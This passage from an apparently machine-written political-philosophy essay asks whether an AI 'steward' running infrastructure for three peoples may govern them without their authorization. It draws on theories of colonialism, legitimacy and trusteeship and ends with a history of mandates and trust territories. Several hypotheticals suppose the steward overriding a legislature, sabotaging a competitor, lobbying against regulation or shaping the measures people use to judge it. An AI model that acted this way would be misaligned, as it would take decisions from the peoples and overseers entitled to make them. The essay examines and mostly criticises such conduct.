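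Renzo argues that this was true even where colonizers ruled through local leaders. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the British governor of Tanganyika, set up local authorities under traditional leaders, saying this would help Africans take part in government. Renzo thinks the scheme would have wronged them even if it had worked as Cameron hoped, because the British would still have been involved in their decisions. The three peoples are in a similar position, since their own institutions carry on while the steward makes some decisions for them.

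Renzo doesn't count pressure alone as colonial rule. If a robber threatens to kill your children unless you open your employer's safe, you still decide to open it, though under duress, whereas if he hypnotizes you, the decision isn't yours. Similarly, if the steward tells A to accept a higher price or lose the service, and A's legislature accepts, A has made its own decision in a bad situation, which it has not done if the steward draws up the list of power cuts itself.

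Colonial rule in Renzo's sense requires authority as well as control. A foreign power that bribes ministers or rigs elections controls a country wrongfully, but it doesn't colonize the country unless the country has no right to object, or everyone acts as if it had none. If A's courts can order the steward to change its list of power cuts, A keeps that right, and a steward that ignored the order would simply be breaking the law. If the contract denies A's courts that power, A has lost its right as well as its control.

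Renzo describes the ruler as "another political community", which a company is not, though he includes the trading companies that ruled parts of India with authority from European states. His wording would not cover a steward without a state behind it, but A's decisions would be no more its own if a company made them than if a state did.

Renzo is also wary of giving people a vote after reshaping what they think. In the late nineteenth century, France offered full citizenship to Africans in its colonies who converted to Christianity and adopted French customs. Renzo argues that their votes couldn't express their own will, because the colonizers had used force to replace the values behind those votes. Similarly, if a steward's AI taught a generation of schoolchildren and punished them for giving disapproved answers about the steward, their later votes on its rules would not express their own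 will. A steward that persuades people with good arguments does not replace their values in this way.

Kant described an independent state as a kind of person. As Miller quotes him, a state is a society that nobody but itself may command or dispose of. It is like a tree with its own roots, and grafting it onto another state would "terminate its existence as a moral personality". Kant was attacking European monarchs' practice of acquiring states by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift. These methods are peaceful, so on his view an outsider can wrong a state without invading it.

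A steward that sells electricity does not acquire a state, but what it imposes is closer to another condition Kant described, that of a colony. He wrote that a victor in war may not reduce the defeated state to a colony, which would keep its own constitution and make its own internal laws while the victor controlled its dealings with other states. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, whom Miller cites, explains that a colonized people is "entirely passive in its relations to others". If the steward uses its cyber defense to control which foreign networks B may connect to, B is passive in one of the kinds of foreign relations that now matter most.

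Kant's account is much less help to people without a state. On his view, neighbors may compel one another to enter a state, but organized states may not do this to each other. Since C has a council but no state, it's unclear whether he would protect it from the steward or tell it to submit to A. Miller argues that Kant thought of peoples as nations, whose characters don't come from their governments. If C is a nation, that reading could give it a moral personality of its own, but it would make Kant a nationalist. The comparison with a person also leaves it unclear why the loss should matter to individuals whose rights are safe. Renzo thinks it matters because people want to shape their lives together with others they value, as a couple wants to decide together how to raise their children. An outsider who overrules the couple wrongs each of them, even if one of them privately wanted what the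 outsider chose.

### Is there anything wrong with benign rule?

Some philosophers think colonialism involves no wrong beyond its killing, theft, exploitation and contempt. Moore (2016) lists Valentini among those who regard colonialism as only contingently unjust. Renzo reports that Valentini finds the idea of a distinctive wrong "intuitively plausible" but rejects it because she thinks nobody has given a convincing account of it. One of her questions is whether the victim would be the group or its members. Renzo answers that it would be both, arguing that when an outsider overrides a family's decision, the wrong to the family consists in the wrong to its members.

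In *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism* (2024), Daniel Weltman defends the skeptical view at length. He is a cosmopolitan, someone who thinks our moral duties don't stop at borders. He says actual colonialism was among the worst things people have done to each other, entirely because of its effects. He then imagines Afghans who flee a famine, take over part of Colorado to grow food, and set up a peaceful democracy that respects everyone's rights. He thinks the Coloradans would not have the kind of complaint that real colonial subjects had.

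Weltman also argues that Ypi's explanation depends on a right to self-determination, the idea it was meant to replace. By Ypi's own account, a colony's institutions could become equal, so only imposing them is always wrong. Similarly, the marriage in her example is wrong because it is forced, whatever the husband is like. Weltman may be right, but this doesn't help the steward, because its peoples would have a complaint on either explanation.

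He rejects the right to self-determination itself because he thinks it conflicts with cosmopolitanism. He argues that a right strong enough to rule out all colonialism would also let a people close its borders and put its own wishes ahead of justice for others. This is a problem for theories that rest on a group's freedom to choose its members. It is less of a problem for Stilz, whose answer to Blake works best if a claim to self-government does not include a general claim to choose one's neighbors.

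Weltman's Colorado case is less decisive than it looks, because the Afghans are starving. Most people think a starving man may take someone else's bread, but they don't conclude that the owner had no right to it. A better test would be whether the residents would have a complaint if the famine ended and the Afghans could safely go home or live under Colorado's government, but kept governing the area because they did it well. Anyone who thinks they would must see something wrong with just rule by outsiders, though Weltman could consistently say they wouldn't.

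Agrawal and Buchanan (2025) argue in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism* that the basic wrong was the colonizers' attitude toward the colonized, whom they regarded as unable to manage their own affairs, like children or mentally incompetent adults. A steward takes this attitude if it refuses C's instruction about clinics because it doesn't trust the council to know which buildings matter. C's inability to build the power system doesn't excuse the steward, since most patients couldn't perform their own operations and doctors still need their consent. But a steward could keep control out of habit, without any opinion of C. On this account, C might then have no complaint of the colonial kind, although it would have just as little control.

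### Where the verdicts part

None of these philosophers has written about A, B or C, so the verdicts in the table are inferences, based on the assumption that the steward is just and can still change its rules alone.

| Account | Does the steward wrong A? | Does it wrong B? | Does it wrong C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stilz: lack of affirmation | Yes, if A's people persistently fail to affirm its rule | Yes, if B's people fail to affirm its rule; the contract helps only if they freely support the government that signed it | Yes, if C is alienated and able to govern itself |
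| Ypi: unequal terms | Yes, because A had no part in setting them | Yes, if the rulers made the deal without their people or the terms were one-sided | Yes, because nobody negotiated with C |
| Renzo: another's will in place of the people's | Yes, if A has no right to overrule it | Probably not, while B's government can end the contract | Yes, if C is a political community and has no right to object |
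| Kant: loss of moral personality | Yes, if A can no longer act for itself toward outsiders | Yes, on the same condition; elections aren't required | Unclear, because C is not a state |
| Agrawal and Buchanan: treating people as incapable | Yes, if the steward takes that attitude | Same | Same |
| Weltman and Valentini: only the usual injustices | No | No | No |

The accounts disagree most about B. Renzo thinks a home-grown tyrant's decisions still belong to his country, so long as the regime isn't so brutal that people can no longer act together. The tyrant wrongs his subjects, but he is part of the community, not an outsider who has taken it over. On that view, B's contract is B's act, and B's people should complain to their own rulers. Ypi, by contrast, says that a beneficial deal is still colonial in how it came about if outsiders obtained it by manipulating a local elite. Her view fits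 this case better, because otherwise a steward could avoid all objections by seeking out peoples whose rulers will sign without asking anyone.

Stilz and Ypi both allow an unauthorized steward to become legitimate, but they disagree about how. Suppose the steward gives every people an equal share in making its rules, and after thirty years the people of A still resent it and want to govern themselves. By Ypi's standard the injustice has probably ended, as it has in Martinique. By Stilz's standard A still has a claim. Now suppose the steward keeps all power to itself and the peoples come to love it. For Ypi, the terms would be as unequal as ever. Stilz could accept the steward if people were free to criticize it, had a dependable way to remove it, and could count as makers of a system that hardly depends on them.

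C's position depends on who counts as a political group. Ypi counts Indigenous and tribal societies, so the steward must deal with C's council even if A's legislature has already agreed. If only states counted, the steward could deal only with A and leave C to complain to A's legislature, where C's members would always be outvoted.

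## Could just results alone give the steward a right to govern?

The steward's best defense is to deny that the right to govern depends on a people's support. Under functionalism, as this view is called, a ruler's right to rule rests only on doing well what morality requires rulers to do. A, B and C need reliable electricity, early warning of epidemics and protection from hackers. The steward provides all of this and treats everyone fairly, so its defenders can argue that it has a right to govern.

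Functionalism is attractive partly because it doesn't require a state to show a clean title to its land. Few states could, since most borders came about through accident or killing. A functionalist can explain why France has a right to govern Languedoc today without defending the thirteenth-century conquest or pretending that the residents agreed to it. By this standard, a steward that never conquered anyone and runs an excellent service seems to do better than many states.

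Anthony Taylor defends a version of functionalism in *Territorial Jurisdiction*. He lists Buchanan, Jeremy Waldron and Jonathan Quong among its other supporters, who disagree about what a state's job is. Buchanan thinks it is protecting human rights. Waldron draws on Kant's theory of the state, and Quong on Rawls's theory of justice, which requires fair shares and opportunities as well as basic rights. Taylor writes about states and their territory, so applying his argument to a steward is an inference.

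Functionalists also disagree about how well a ruler must do the job. Suppose we could score governments out of 100 for justice, with a pass mark of 60. A's government scores 70, and the steward would score 85. On the threshold version, A's government has passed, so nobody may push it aside, even to govern better. On the maximizing version, whoever would govern most justly has the right to rule, so that right belongs to the steward.

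But the maximizing version also puts the steward's own right to govern at risk. If a rival launched a better system next spring that would score 86, the steward would lose that right the same day. The steward needs the maximizing version to defend its claim against A's government and the threshold version to defend it against competitors, and it can't rely on both.

### When one state quietly takes over another

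Critics attack functionalism with cases that Taylor calls ideal takeovers, in which one state takes control of another's territory without violence, respects everyone's rights, and then governs justly. Stilz's Franco-Libya example comes close, apart from the overthrow of Qaddafi. Most people think the new ruler has no right to be there, which is hard to explain if good government is all that matters.

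A functionalist could answer, as Valentini has suggested, that international law should ban all takeovers because most would be violent and predatory. This doesn't satisfy Taylor, who wants to know what is wrong with a peaceful and just takeover itself. Valentini's suggestion makes a decent policy argument about stewards, since governments that can't tell a just steward from one that only seems just might sensibly forbid any steward to govern without authorization. But that wouldn't show that a just steward who governed without authorization had wronged anybody.

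Taylor thinks the critics have treated three separate complaints about functionalism as one: that it would let a just state annex any state that governs badly, that it can't explain why a just occupier must leave, and that it forgives old wrongs too quickly.

The complaint about badly governed states begins with the standard a state must meet to be protected from interference. If the standard is high, a moderately unjust state loses all protection, and a better-run neighbor may annex it. If it is so low that any state that keeps order meets it, a government that persecutes a minority in an orderly way is protected from all interference.

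Taylor responds by dropping the single pass mark. He compares a state's rights to a person's rights against harm, which she can lose by degrees. A pickpocket loses his right not to have his wrist grabbed but keeps his right not to be shot. A state that commits minor injustices might lose its protection against economic sanctions but keep its protection against invasion. The worse its injustices, the more interference it becomes liable to. Interfering with a liable state might still be wrong if it would hurt too many bystanders.

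On this view, a state that protects basic rights fairly well but distributes wealth unfairly is not liable to annexation, but one that routinely leaves people without basic rights may be, if the takeover would do more good than harm. Even then, Taylor asks whether something milder would work, just as you may not break an attacker's arm if breaking his finger would stop him. When a state fails only because it lacks money, technology or trained people, outsiders can supply what is missing without taking over.

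This last point matters a great deal to A, B and C because they lack the technology. Their inability to build the steward's AI is a reason to help them rather than to rule them. The steward might reply that it already helps them by running the system, and that handing over the underlying models would be dangerous. Both claims may be true, but they justify keeping control only of the models, not of decisions such as which suburb loses power first.

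### Why may people refuse a better ruler?

Whether a takeover is proportionate depends on its harms and benefits, and a functionalist like Taylor measures both by justice. This is awkward for Taylor, because a takeover that would make a country more just then seems to do no harm at all.

The natural duty of justice requires people to support just institutions, but he doesn't think it requires them to bring about the most justice possible. He imagines an election in which the Equality Party has the most just program, while the Sufficiency Party promises only that everyone will have enough. Someone who votes for the Sufficiency Party isn't doing the best she could, but forcing her to vote the other way would be a serious injustice. Likewise, a talented campaigner is allowed to spend her weekends gardening instead of campaigning.

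People may not use this freedom to violate basic rights. Nor may each household choose which state to pay taxes to, since no state could then settle disputes or keep a common set of rules. Refusing a foreign takeover usually neither violates basic rights nor prevents a state from doing these things, so residents of a moderately unjust state may refuse one even if it would give them fairer institutions. A foreign ruler who ignores their refusal forces them to serve a goal they have no enforceable duty to serve.

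The same reasoning protects A. If A's legislature used to decide the order of power cuts and the steward's software replaced the legislature's list without asking, this was a small takeover, and the steward can't defend it by showing that its own list is fairer. Functionalism therefore gives the steward less support than it first seems to, at least on Taylor's version, because a reasonably just people may keep its own arrangements even when better ones are available.

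Taylor insists that he reaches this result without relying on the value of self-determination. He thinks free and equal people choosing principles of justice would plausibly give one another some slack, so the slack is part of justice. But his examples concern one person deciding for herself, whereas a country refuses a takeover as a whole. Suppose 55 percent of B's residents want to refuse the steward and 45 percent would welcome it. Giving each of them the same freedom doesn't explain why B's majority decides for everybody in B, when a majority of A, B and C together might decide differently. Stilz answers this with her account of what makes a group a people, and it's not clear that Taylor can do without something similar.

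### Leaving after an occupation, and paying for old wrongs

Stilz's example of an American zone annexed after a just occupation of Germany is harder for functionalists, because the new rulers did nothing wrong in arriving and govern well afterward. Taylor answers it with a theory of secession. Buchanan thinks a region may leave a state only if the state has treated it with serious injustice. Other philosophers think a region may leave even a just state if its people are willing and able to run a sufficiently just state of their own. Taylor argues that functionalists can accept this broader right. If they do, the Germans may leave as soon as they can govern themselves justly, and the Americans must let them.

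Some people fear that the generous right would make states splinter endlessly. Taylor replies that nobody can consistently reject it and still condemn the annexation of the American zone. The annexed Germans, like people in a region that wants to leave a just state, live under rule that began justly and treats them justly but feels alien to them. Taylor notes that Stilz also accepts a version of the generous right. Buchanan doesn't, so he would need another explanation of why the Americans must leave.

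On the generous view, a people may take back from the steward the decisions it is willing and able to make justly. If "able" meant able to run the whole system alone, A, B and C might never qualify. But C's council could decide when its clinics lose power without running any of it.

A. John Simmons, who raises the complaint about old wrongs, imagines that the United States moves its southern border barriers several miles into Mexico, makes the residents citizens and governs them well. Mexico protests but can do nothing more. Simmons thinks functionalists must say that last week's wrong has already faded. Taylor grants that the United States could eventually gain a right to the land, perhaps long after everyone involved had died. But he thinks governing justly includes righting the state's past wrongs, and the United States owes Mexico the land. As long as it keeps the land, it stays liable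 to some interference and so lacks a full right to govern there.

Functionalists disagree about whether past wrongs affect the right to rule. *The Irrelevance of History*, which defends what it calls pure functionalism, argues that they don't, although annexation can still be wrong. Li (2024) takes the opposite view in *Justifying the State, Individual Uptake, and Territorial Annexation*, rejecting the idea that a state is justified if it benefits its population overall, whatever the population thinks of it. On that view, an annexing state could "whitewash" its unjust gains by serving the annexed people well. Li thinks only the annexed people's own response can show that the wrong has been put right.

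Suppose the steward won B's contract by secretly disabling a competitor's system, and has served B well ever since. For a pure functionalist, the sabotage doesn't affect its right to govern now. For Taylor, the steward owes compensation, and perhaps a new and honest competition, before it can claim a full right. Li was writing about annexed populations, but by the same reasoning even generous compensation wouldn't be enough until B's people accepted it. Li's view seems the most plausible of the three, since a wrongdoer shouldn't be the one to decide whether it has made amends. But it makes a people's actual attitude matter again, which functionalists wanted to avoid.

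### If nobody governed AI before

The steward has a stronger case where it hasn't replaced anyone. Until recently no legislature had decided when an AI system may disconnect a hospital it suspects of carrying a computer virus, because no such system existed. If no institution governs advanced AI, the steward can say it has taken nothing from anyone.

Buchanan's rule against unjustly displacing a legitimate state gives no ground for complaint here. It also would not cover a steward that prevented an institution from forming. If the steward paid lobbyists to defeat a bill that would have given A an AI regulator, it would keep A from governing the matter without displacing any regulator.

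Buchanan's *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002) sets a harder test for the steward because it requires democratic authorization wherever that is possible. A's legislature could vote on the steward's rules, so the steward can't claim a right to govern A merely because the matter is new. B has no elected institutions, and if an honest vote is impossible there, the same steward making the same decisions might be legitimate in B but illegitimate in A.

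That result looks odd, but it depends on whether the steward is wielding political power. Buchanan defines political power as trying to hold a monopoly, within a jurisdiction, on making, applying and enforcing laws. Prison managers also make and enforce rules, but they use power delegated by the state. A steward that ran the power cuts under A's law would be like the prison managers, and any question about its right to do so would be a question about A's government. A steward that ignored A's law and enforced its own list would be competing with the state. A foreign army can satisfy Buchanan's definition, so being an outsider doesn't by itself exclude the steward.

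On Stilz's account, a people that could run just institutions of its own, and would support them more willingly, can have a claim to govern a matter before it has passed any law on it. She also has a historical reason to distrust the argument that nobody was displaced. A colonizer could have used the same argument, since most precolonial governments weren't legitimate states by Buchanan's standard.

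Legislatures often have no laws on AI because they haven't had time to pass them. Australia's plan to make AI companies report incidents came two months after its government learned of the OpenAI break-in, so the earlier gap in the law didn't mean Australians had left the matter to OpenAI.

Suppose a town has never put traffic lights at a busy junction, and a local firm sends two of its staff to direct the cars every morning. They do it well. Drivers should follow their signals, and nobody can fairly complain that they started. But when the town installs lights, the firm can't refuse to leave on the grounds that it got there first.

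Li sets out Simmons's distinction between a justified state and a legitimate one, which fits this case well. A justified ruler may do a job because somebody has to, while a legitimate ruler is entitled to be the one who does it. Anyone may step in to stop an assault without wronging the attacker, but that gives nobody an exclusive right to police the street. Where no institution exists, good results may justify the steward in acting, but they don't entitle it to keep out an institution that a people later builds.

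### Does knowing best give a right to decide?

A defender might say that anyone can direct traffic, as the firm at the junction does, but the steward's AI may predict epidemics or spot cyberattacks better than any official could. Perhaps someone who knows much better than everyone else what to do has a right to decide.

Buchanan's article contains a good reply. He calls a skilled car mechanic authoritative about cars. If she tells you to replace the brakes, her advice is a compelling reason to do it. You'd be foolish to ignore her, but you wouldn't wrong her, and she may not take your keys and replace the brakes by force. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring a right to command from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy".

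*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies Estlund's point to AI. One of its examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it when sentencing, provided they received warnings about its limitations. Rost reads the ruling as allowing the program to inform a sentence but not determine it. Later research found that the program predicted no better than untrained volunteers. He argues that accuracy wouldn't give even an excellent program a right to decide on anyone's liberty.

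Competence is relevant to authority, though. On the philosopher Joseph Raz's account, someone has legitimate authority over you if you act better on the reasons you already have by following her instructions than by relying on your own judgment. You need to check her record, but you don't need to understand her reasoning. Many people trust central banks and public health agencies on roughly this basis. A steward with twenty years of excellent results might seem to qualify.

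Rost calls the defense from results the strongest case for AI rule, but he thinks it fails for a superintelligent system, one that far exceeds any human institution across most areas of government. Raz's test works only if people can judge the ruler's performance for themselves. A superintelligent system could influence the measures people used to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people cared about. People would then have to rely on the system's judgment to decide whether to trust it.

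His argument is conceptual, and it concerns a system far more advanced than the steward's work in A, B and C requires. It also applies more strongly to some tasks than to others. If the steward says its power cuts are fair, A's auditors can count how many hours each suburb went without power. If it says blocking 300 foreign websites prevented a disaster, they may have no way to check, because nobody can observe attacks that didn't happen. The steward would then have the weakest evidence for its right to decide in the cases where its advantage over everyone else was greatest.

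Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, make a different objection. They accept that good outcomes matter to legitimacy, but think legitimacy also depends on conditional authorization, which voters can later withdraw. They ask "who is qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent?" and argue that if people came to regard an AI as superintelligent, they would lose the confidence to overrule it, making the authorization unconditional in practice.

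That is a prediction about how people would behave, and it could be wrong. Patients refuse operations that their surgeons recommend, usually without thinking that they know more about surgery. They can refuse because everyone agrees that the decision is theirs. A superior adviser threatens conditional authorization when there is also a rule that the best-informed party decides. A legislature that could cancel the steward's instructions, and sometimes did, would keep its authorization conditional however clever the AI was.

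The steward might also claim to know what people want better than their representatives do. Revel and Pénigaud discuss Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews one chosen voter and then decides who will run the country. They answer that voters can see how an election counts each person equally, but can't check how such a machine weighed them or hold it responsible for its choice. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that even correct decisions look arbitrary to people who get no reasons for them, can't tell who made them and can't have anyone reconsider them. This concerns whether people will accept an AI's decisions, so it doesn't by itself show that the decisions lack authority, but it suggests that people could be restless even under a steward with a perfect record.

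### If most people care only about results

All these replies assume that people care who governs them, but Stilz's Einstein did not. If most people in A are like him, a functionalist can fairly ask whom the steward is wronging.

The steward's rule would still wrong some of A's people. Suppose 70 percent of A's adults care only about results. The other 30 percent are 18 million people, more than three times the adult population of B. But if they live scattered among neighbors who care only about results, they are in the same position as the socialist who would prefer a different state, and Stilz would have to concede that A's claim against the steward is weak.

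C might be quite different. If nine in ten of its members care about running their own affairs, C keeps its claim whatever A's voters think. The steward can't average the two peoples' attitudes, just as it couldn't add up their votes.

People like Einstein also have their own reason to be wary of the steward. Someone who feels no loyalty to his insurance company can leave when the premiums go up, but A, B and C have no other supplier. A sensible person who cared only about results would want some way to correct the steward if the results got worse. He wouldn't mind whether the people who held that power shared his nationality, but he would want them to have to live with the consequences, and his own legislature is an obvious candidate.

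We would need surveys to find out how many people are like Einstein, but an ordinary opinion poll would be a poor way to do it. Revel and Pénigaud point out that polls collect quick answers to questions that someone else has framed, and that people's stated preferences depend on the alternatives they think they have. If a poll asked people to choose between reliable electricity and a national electricity board, most would presumably choose reliable electricity. They might still care who ran the grid if it was equally reliable either way.

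A better survey would hold the service fixed and change only who made the rules. It might tell one group that their own parliament decides the order of power cuts, tell another that a foreign company does, and compare how far each group accepts the same decision. Researchers could repeat the questions after people had discussed the issue, as James Fishkin does in his deliberative polls. They would have to count A, B and C separately and make sure that the steward's own AI hadn't shaped the answers.

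### Correcting a people's mistakes

Suppose A does take back the power to decide, and decides badly. Its legislature votes that during electricity shortages, factories will keep their supply and a poor suburb will be cut off first. The cuts last an hour and endanger nobody's health, but the rule is unfair. The steward could quietly substitute a better one. Whether it may do so depends on whether a legitimate state has a right to act unjustly without interference, which philosophers sometimes call a right to do wrong.

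Stilz thinks legitimate states have such a right. Taylor reaches much the same conclusion about moderate injustices, because people who may choose the Sufficiency Party may also live under the laws it passes. On both views, the steward should leave the list alone but may publish its objections.

The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman, whom Taylor counts as a functionalist, disagrees with Stilz. He accepts that individuals may behave badly without anyone having a right to stop them, as when someone refuses to do an easy favor. But he denies that this protects acts that violate other people's rights, such as theft. If the people in the suburb have a right to equal treatment, A's legislature violates it, so on his view its conduct is not protected either.

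Wellman's argument is persuasive about individuals and may be right about states too, but it does little to establish the steward's right to govern. That A has no right to its unfair rule doesn't mean that any outsider may replace it. Interference by the steward would have to be proportionate and necessary, and the suburb's residents can campaign, sue or vote. A steward that silently corrected each unjust law would also leave A's legislature with only the choices the steward approved of. Similarly, a teenager isn't independent if her father reverses every decision he thinks unwise, even if he is usually right.

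The answer changes when the policy is much worse. Suppose A's legislature puts C's clinics at the bottom of the list, and patients on dialysis will die in a long power cut. This violates basic rights, so it goes beyond the freedom that Taylor allows, and C's council has already asked for the opposite. The steward may keep the clinics running, but by Taylor's reasoning it may interfere only as much as the injustice requires. It should therefore restore power to the clinics and leave the rest of A's list unchanged.

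## What happened when outsiders governed other peoples in trust?

Since 1997 a foreign diplomat in Sarajevo has had the power to overrule elected politicians and put a better law in place, as the steward might do with A's unfair list of power cuts. He is the latest of many outsiders who have governed other peoples, claiming to do so for those peoples' good. Their histories give some evidence on whether such rulers leave, whether anyone can hold them to their promises, and whether good government wins people over. The population figures below are rough.

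| Ruler | Basis of its claim | People governed | Period | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | A Mughal grant, conquest and a British charter | 30 million in 1783, by Edmund Burke's estimate | 1765–1858 | The British government took over |
| States holding League of Nations mandates | Article 22 of the League's Covenant | 20 million | From about 1920 to the 1940s | Independence for a few territories, UN trusteeship for most |
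| States holding UN trust territories | Agreements with the UN | 20 million | 1946–1994 | Independence, or union with another state |
| United Nations in East Timor | A Security Council resolution | 800,000 | 1999–2002 | Independence |
| High Representative in Bosnia | The 1995 peace agreement, with wider powers from 1997 | 3.5 million | Since 1995 | Still in office |

### A company that became a government

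English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade in Asia. In 1764 it defeated the Mughal emperor's army, and in 1765 it began to govern on a large scale when the emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighboring provinces. Five years later, famine killed a large part of Bengal's population while the company went on collecting taxes. The company is the closest precedent for a private steward because it answered to shareholders in London, governed peoples with different languages and religions, and held part of its power by contract.

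By 1783 Parliament was debating whether to take away the East India Company's power to govern in India. The company's defenders replied that Parliament must respect the rights granted by its charter. Edmund Burke answered in his *Speech on Fox's India Bill* that the company's charter created power, whereas Magna Carta limited it. He argued that political power over other people is a trust, not held for the holder's own benefit, and that "it is of the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable". He concluded that Parliament could take the power back, provided the abuse affected something important, was serious and habitual, and could not be cured while the company kept its existing form.

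Burke did not think the company needed the consent of the Indians it governed. He wanted it to answer to Parliament, which had granted the charter, and he declined to condemn rule by merchants in principle. This puts him closer to the functionalists than to Stilz. Under his four conditions, a steward that governed justly would keep its power even without authorization, because a trustee loses its right through abuse.

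The Commons passed the bill, but the Lords rejected it under pressure from George III. In 1784 a milder act placed a government board over the company's political decisions. Burke then led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, its former governor-general, whom the Lords acquitted in 1795 after a seven-year trial. Later acts ended the company's trade, and from 1833 it held its Indian territories in trust for the Crown.

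Indians could petition, go to the company's courts or rebel. In the early 1850s associations in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras asked Parliament to give Indians a share in making the laws, but Parliament renewed the company's powers without doing so. In 1857 much of the company's Bengal army, which was mostly Indian, mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. Parliament abolished company rule the next year, but the British Crown then ruled India until 1947.

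### A sacred trust with a weak supervisor

After the First World War the victors took over Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire and agreed to hold them as mandates from the League of Nations. Article 22 of the League's Covenant described the inhabitants as peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" and called their well-being "a sacred trust of civilisation".

The Covenant promised more to the former Ottoman lands, where the wishes of the communities were to be "a principal consideration" in choosing the power that would rule them. An American commission toured Syria in 1919 and found strong opposition to French rule. France got the mandate anyway, and its army defeated the Syrian government's forces in 1920.

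A Permanent Mandates Commission supervised the ruling states. Stilz recounts that its members were often former colonial administrators, and that it required annual reports and investigated and publicized abuses. People in the mandates could petition the commission, but only through the government they were complaining about. The commission did not visit the territories.

Petitioning did little for Western Samoa. New Zealand had governed the islands since 1914, and about a fifth of Samoans died of influenza in 1918 after its officials let an infected ship dock. In 1928 Olaf Nelson, a merchant who led the opposition, went to Geneva to support a petition signed by thousands of Samoans. The League of Nations' Permanent Mandates Commission refused to hear him and blamed him for the unrest. The following year New Zealand police fired on a march in Apia and killed at least eight people, including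 a high chief who was calling for peace.

The historian Susan Pedersen, in *The Guardians* (2015), doubts that the mandates were better governed than ordinary colonies. She thinks the difference was publicity, because governments that had once answered to nobody outside now had to defend their conduct in public every year. That gave their opponents information and an audience, though it seldom changed a decision.

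In 1931 Britain told the League of Nations' Permanent Mandates Commission that Iraq was ready for independence. The commission worried about the country's minorities but accepted guarantees of their protection. The mandate ended in 1932, and the next year Iraqi troops massacred Assyrian Christians. Britain kept its air bases, so it gave up little by leaving. South Africa, by contrast, refused to place South West Africa under UN trusteeship, ignored the General Assembly's 1966 vote to end the mandate, and stayed until the territory became independent as Namibia in 1990.

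### Eleven trust territories

The founders of the United Nations tried to repair some of these faults. Their Charter made self-government or independence the goal for every trust territory, according to the freely expressed wishes of its people. Half the seats on the Trusteeship Council, which supervised the territories, went to states that ran none of them. The Council sent missions to the territories and heard petitioners in person. The territories were ten former mandates and Italy's former colony of Somaliland.

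Even so, the Council rarely stopped a powerful trustee from doing what it wanted. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb sickened people on Rongelap, in the Marshall Islands. The islands were a trust territory under American rule, and their leaders petitioned the Council to end the tests. The Council recommended precautions and let the tests continue. The United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the islands between 1946 and 1958.

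Australia governed the Pacific island of Nauru on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand, and all three used the island's phosphate as cheap fertilizer. By the 1960s mining was ruining so much of the land that Australia offered to move the whole population to an island off Queensland. The Nauruans refused because they would not have governed themselves there as a people. They became independent in 1968, which gave them the standing to sue that they had lacked as wards. In 1989 they sued Australia over the damage, which led to a settlement of 107 million Australian dollars.

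The UN also had to decide whose votes to count together, as the steward would with A, B and C. In 1956 it held a plebiscite in British Togoland on joining the Gold Coast, soon to become Ghana. Most voters in the south opposed joining, but the UN counted the territory as one, and the overall majority was in favor. In the British Cameroons five years later, it counted north and south separately, so the north joined Nigeria and the south joined Cameroon. Neither ballot offered immediate independence as a separate state. How the UN counted the votes probably mattered more to the people of southern Togoland than any judgment the Trusteeship Council made of British rule.

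The last trusteeship ended in October 1994, when Palau became independent in free association with the United States. The UN Trusteeship Council suspended its work a month later.

### Why the UN stopped asking whether peoples were ready

The League's language implied that a people held in trust had to develop before its trustee could leave. In December 1960 the General Assembly rejected that assumption in Resolution 1514, its declaration on the independence of colonial peoples. It declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Eighty-nine states voted in favor, none voted against, and nine abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. The next day, in Resolution 1541, the Assembly accepted that a people could also achieve self-government by freely associating with another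 state or by joining one.

The states that voted for the rule had good reason to distrust judgments of readiness. The ruler usually made the judgment, had an interest in the answer, and controlled the schools and civil service that were supposed to make people ready. After running the Congo for half a century, Belgium left it in June 1960 with at most a few dozen university graduates.

The Congo also gives some support to the case for delaying independence. Its army mutinied within a week of independence, its richest province seceded, and UN troops were already there when the Assembly voted. A colonial official could argue that another ten years of preparation would have saved lives, but he would have to explain why Belgium would have used those years better than the previous fifty.

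The word "pretext" leaves some room for interpretation. A delay of a few months to organize an election might not be a pretext, but an open-ended delay until the ruler was satisfied almost certainly would be. Stilz allows more delay than the Assembly did, since she would let an impartial institution decide whether a people can govern itself justly. By inference, the resolution would bar the steward from refusing C's council a say over power cuts on the grounds that the councilors don't yet understand electricity grids, though it would not oblige the steward to give them the control room.

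### Thirty-one months in East Timor

East Timor is the only case here in which the people voted before the trustee arrived. In August 1999, after 24 years of Indonesian occupation, 78.5 percent of voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia. Under the agreement that set up the ballot, the UN would then take over and lead the territory to independence. The ballot paper mentioned only separation from Indonesia, so voters authorized UN rule indirectly at best, though they still had more say than the Syrians or the Samoans did.

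Militias and Indonesian soldiers responded to East Timor's vote for independence by burning much of the country. In October 1999 the Security Council created a transitional administration with all legislative and executive authority, including over the courts. In practice the Brazilian diplomat Sérgio Vieira de Mello held this authority alone. He set up a consultative council of fifteen, eleven of them Timorese, but could ignore its advice. In *The UN's Kingdom of East Timor* (2000), Jarat Chopra, who had run the administration's district offices and resigned, compared the UN's position to that of a pre-constitutional king.

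Timorese leaders complained too, and had some success. By the summer of 2000 they held half the posts in a joint cabinet. Voters elected an assembly in August 2001 to write a constitution, and the country became independent on 20 May 2002. Vieira de Mello had reasons to share power early. The UN wanted to leave, the Timorese had a recognized leadership that had won the referendum, and no member state stood to profit from a longer stay the way Britain, Australia and New Zealand had from Nauru.

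Four years later, the dismissal of several hundred soldiers set off fighting that drove about 150,000 people from their homes, and foreign troops returned. Some observers concluded that the UN had left too soon, while others thought it had done too much of the governing itself and trained too few Timorese to take over. Both explanations fit the events, and one case isn't enough to choose between them.

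### A High Representative above the parliaments

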